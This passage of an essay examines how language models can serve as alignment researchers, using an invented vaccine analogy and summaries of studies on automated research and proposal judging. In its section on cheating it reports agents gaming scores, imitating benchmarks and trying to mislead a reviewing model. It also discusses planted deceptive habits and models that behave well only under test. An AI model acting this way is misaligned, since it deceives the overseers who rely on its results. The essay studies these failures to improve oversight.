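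The largest gap is between these models and the systems Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which would be able to create options that nobody had thought to include in training. People invented contraception and ice cream, but no experiment has given an AI system comparable freedom to change its own circumstances. For those systems, the argument still relies partly on evolution, and Pope's objection applies fully.

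Researchers could narrow the gap by extending Brown and Young's approach to language models of increasing size. They would predict from each model's training how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, then test those predictions. If the predictions became less accurate as the models became more capable, that would be a much better reason for concern than anything about human evolution.

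## Relying on models for alignment research ideas

People have spent years arguing about the evolution analogy alone. A language model can produce dozens more analogies in an afternoon, and AI companies have begun to use models as alignment researchers, so nobody can give every suggestion that much attention. Ideas that anyone can test in a few hours don't need it, because they do little harm if they are wrong. An untestable idea needs more attention because it may influence decisions for years.

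Alignment ideas fall roughly into three groups. Some aim to reduce a failure that a test can measure. Others lead to experiments that researchers can run but will interpret differently. The rest are arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody has a test for them. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly separates "number-go-up" tasks, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual research.

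### One analogy, three claims

Suppose a model compares honesty under pressure to immunity. Some vaccines expose the body to a weakened germ so that the body can fight off the real one. By analogy, developers could put an AI system under mild pressure to say something false, reward it for telling the truth anyway, and expect it to withstand stronger pressure later. This example is invented, but models readily suggest analogies like it, and it can support each kind of claim.

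| Kind of idea | The claim | What researchers can check | What the analogy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored failure | A small model trained this way will agree with users' mistakes less often | Its score on tests it didn't train on | One cheap trial |
| Disputed experiment | The same training will remove a deceptive habit that researchers planted in a model | Whether the habit still appears, but not directly why it stopped | Rival explanations to separate |
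| Untested argument | A system trained this way will stay honest once it is more capable than its overseers | Nothing yet | A question to work on |

A researcher can test the first claim without relying on any claim about vaccines. If the score doesn't improve, the researcher has lost about an hour.

The second claim is harder to test, because if the planted habit stops appearing, the training may have removed it, or the model may have learned to recognise the tests and behave well in them. Certain vaccines prevent illness without preventing infection, so a person who looks healthy can still carry the germ. This analogy is a reason to check whether a model that behaves well in tests still has the habit, but it gives no reason to expect one result over the other.

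The third claim is based on the idea that immunity lasts. In the body, it can last because memory cells survive for years after the vaccine is gone. A neural network has no separate store of this kind, and further training changes the same weights that hold what the network learned earlier.

The mapping also changes after the first claim. In that claim, the germ corresponds to pressure from a user, which comes from outside the model. In the other two, the threat is the model's own behaviour, which is more like a cancer than an infection. Someone who trusts the analogy because the first trial worked might not notice that the third claim relies on a different analogy.

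### Ideas that a score can check

The best evidence on the first kind of idea comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten failures in small open models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the process was as follows:

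1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five others work in parallel. Each chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it, and the agent starts again.

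This goes on for up to 48 hours or until progress stops. The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes:

$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$

They then take the geometric mean, which a poor result on any one benchmark lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40.

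The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also had to preserve the model's general abilities, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to game the scores.

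Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the highest would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average by chance.

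A second comparison is more informative about the value of an idea. In 30 new runs, the researchers started the agents from the human ideas, and in another 30 they let the agents choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. The starting point seems to have mattered little because the agents had a score to guide them and could keep revising. This is close to what the testing view predicts.

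#### Cheating

An agent that works for a score may find ways to raise it without fixing the failure. The researchers had a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. In 10 it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One agent planned to train on something very like the sycophancy test and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

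Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none of them as a winner. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the reviewer, so if it doesn't recognise a trick as cheating, it could use the trick as the agent and then approve it as the reviewer. The researchers also say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

#### Where the winning ideas came from

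Chen and colleagues sorted the methods by type, and most came from the leading papers on each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When they removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, it closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%, though they tried this only once.

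The study does not report whether any winning method began as an analogy with another field. It is therefore good evidence that models can adapt known methods when they have a reliable score, but almost no evidence on whether analogies between distant fields help. The vaccination proposal would probably have added little, because without its medical vocabulary it resembles what nearly all the sycophancy methods already did.

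The closest thing to a test of unusual ideas was a pair of runs in which an agent could pursue a method only if a model rated it novel enough. On a scale of 1 to 100, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores for human ideas. Benchmark scores stayed about the same or improved. But in a separate audit, in which another model held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Requiring more novel ideas from a model can therefore help, provided that someone then tests the result on a measure the model wasn't optimizing.

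#### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher with many analogies also has to decide which to try first and when to give up on one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model being tested proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on a single GPU, and the model interpreted the results. The eight tasks were problems in AI development, such as choosing training data, and each allowed up to 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task served as the standard.

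The multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 GPU hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Excluding one task it refused, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

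Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. They also gave the model the problem, so it didn't have to judge whether it was worth solving. Under those conditions, a weak analogy uses up one experiment, and the result helps the model choose better next time. When the problem is a failure that can be scored, it now seems reasonable to let a model propose analogies, test them and discard most of them itself.

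### When expert opinion is the only yardstick

Most proposals in the second group and all in the third lack a score that settles whether they were right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least pick out the safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a model's defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after release. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

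The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

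The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would usually give between 40% and 60%, so even this result could be due to chance, and the other models all scored within that range. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one of them reached 60% would be between a third and a half.

Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, though. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and it got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is low enough to suggest a bias. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs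 by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

People usually ask a model for an analogy with a question in mind. A model with this bias overrates any analogy that answers the question, so it is a poor judge of whether its own suggestion is worth pursuing.

#### How much the human figure means

The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and rating 15 proposals across five questions, and another 60 minutes discussing them. That is about ten minutes per proposal, hardly enough to form a considered view of a research plan. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% therefore applies to people who had discussed the proposals, and to pairs chosen because somebody felt strongly about them. It doesn't show that a lone expert with a few minutes judges better than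 a model.

The models may also be capable of more than the test showed. They wrote at most a few thousand tokens per judgement, had no partner to argue with and apparently could not search the web. Baig and colleagues did give them the experts' scoring guide and examples of earlier preferences. The examples helped only some models, and the models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

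More time would not remove all the disagreement among people. The researchers analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 23% to people expecting different results from the same kind of experiment, and 21% to people valuing importance, novelty and ease differently. Experts who agreed could also still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, and in the Stanford study reviewers' scores for written ideas poorly predicted how the ideas turned out.

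### Errors that survive review

If models can't reliably judge such proposals, people have to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that this will be enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways.

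Their first reason is that optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. For example, suppose a body of work contains 50 easy errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 10% of the time. The agents fix each error the reviewers find.

| Review | Easy errors beforehand | Hard errors beforehand | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
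| First | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Second | 5 | 45 | 18% |
| Third | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11% |

The work does improve, but reviewers find only four or five errors in the third review, compared with 50 in the first, so they may think the work is nearly free of errors when about 36 remain. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a model is rewarded when reviewers approve its work, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, but the reward doesn't discourage the mistakes they miss.

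Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems are likely to make different kinds of mistakes than people do, and may offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Reviewers learn from experience where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, but that experience may not help in reviewing a model's work.

Their last reason concerns agreement. AI systems often share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors may be more closely correlated than those of human researchers. Averaging several opinions helps much less when that is so. If $n$ opinions have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, they are worth only

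$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten opinions are worth 1.8, and even a million would be worth no more than 2. So if ten copies of a model all endorse the vaccination analogy, that is barely better than one endorsement. Models from different companies may help more, although the analogies they produce overlap too.

This is an argument about what is likely to happen, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. Anthropic's study offers some support, since its agents converged on the same few methods and a few looked for wording that would get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. Human researchers also share mistakes, as physicists did about the ether. But the physicists had decades to find theirs, and a company deciding whether to release a system may have weeks.

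### Checking the output and checking the process

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines who produced it and how. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check the text or look into the author and how the book was written. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and process becomes more important as the output becomes harder to evaluate.

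A scientist who reads a colleague's argument usually has good grounds to think that the colleague was trying to get it right, and relies on this more than they may realise. There is less evidence of this kind about a model, which may have learned to produce whatever reviewers approve. Scientists may therefore need to examine an argument from a model more closely than they would if a colleague had written it.

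Researchers can check a model's analogy by testing whether the proposed relation holds in the target domain. They can also check the process that produced it by asking whether the model would have offered the same comparison for a different problem, whether its training rewarded it for sounding insightful, and how its earlier analogies turned out. A good record on other tasks may not carry over to alignment research, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

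Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is "a real shot at safely automating alignment research". He proposes first automating the part that experiments can check. Those automated researchers would then do a huge amount of work on methods for checking the rest, such as ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, see what is happening inside a model, and predict how training will generalise. Other sciences, and AI development itself, face many of the same difficulties, so he thinks companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he cautions that mistakes in those areas may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late.

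The first half of the plan looks more realistic than it did a year or two ago. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment training data for an unfinished version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures.

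Whether the second half works depends on what is supposed to carry over. The evidence so far is discouraging for the hope that models which get good at checkable research will also develop good judgement about uncheckable research. Baig and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. But the plan can also work through better tools. For example, researchers could plant known errors in safety arguments and score review methods by how many they catch. Finding errors would then be a task with a score, and automated researchers do well on such tasks. This would still leave out the kinds of error that nobody knows how to plant, which are mostly what the institute's argument is about.

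### Four things to ask for

Someone who wants to use models' analogies in alignment research doesn't have to wait for this to be settled. The evidence supports asking for four things before an analogy influences anything expensive:

1. The mapping: which parts correspond, and which relation between them carries the conclusion.
2. The breaking point: where the correspondence stops, and whether the conclusion lies beyond it.
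3. A risky prediction: a result that should not occur if the match is real.
4. An independent source: evidence for the key relation that did not come from the model.

In the vaccination proposal, the germ corresponds to pressure from users, the weakened germ to mild pressure, and immune memory to the changes in the weights. The important relation is that exposure to a weak form causes resistance to a strong one. Because models overrate proposals that answer the question they were given, it is better to have a model criticise the mapping in a new conversation that leaves out the original question. A critic choosing between two analogies should see them in both orders.

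A researcher can ask the model where the analogy fails, but it may miss some of the failures. If the institute is right, a reviewer is also likely to miss the others, so a person should look for at least one more in the target field. This analogy fails partly because users are sometimes right. The body gains nothing by letting a germ in, but a model that resists all pressure will also reject correct advice. Such a model would get full marks on a sycophancy benchmark in which users are always wrong.

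The proposal leaves out that immunity is usually specific, and this fact gives the researcher a prediction to test. A measles vaccine doesn't protect against polio, so if the training really works like vaccination, practice against flattery should help against flattery and do little against threats. If it helps equally with both, the training works some other way. The model may have learned to repeat its first answer, which the researcher could check with conversations in which the user is right. Training that helps equally with both could still be useful, but there would be no reason to expect it to behave like a vaccine in other ways. The researcher should write the prediction down before running the experiment, as Anthropic's agents had to do with their methods, and include a comparison model that trains on the same questions without any pressure.

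Experiments on people are an independent source, unlike a second conversation with the same model. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read weak attacks on a belief, along with rebuttals, were better at resisting stronger attacks later. He called this inoculation, and his work is probably in every large model's training text, so the model's suggestion and McGuire's theory shouldn't count as independent support for the idea. His data still count because he collected them from people long before language models existed, but they show only that the relation holds for human beliefs.

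The amount of effort should depend on the kind of claim. For a scored failure, running the trial may take less work than answering any of the four requests carefully, so it makes sense to run it and save the effort for checking the winner on tests that weren't used to choose it. When people dispute what an experiment means, all four requests are worth making, and the prediction matters most because it can separate the rival explanations. With the planted deceptive habit, for instance, the researcher could say in advance how the model should behave, if the habit is really gone, in situations that look nothing like a test.

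The claim that a vaccinated system would stay honest after becoming more capable than its overseers fails the third request, since nobody can yet name a result that would count against it. It can go on a list of open questions, where it may prompt someone to study whether honesty survives further training in today's models. It should not be used as a reason to think a system is safe to release.
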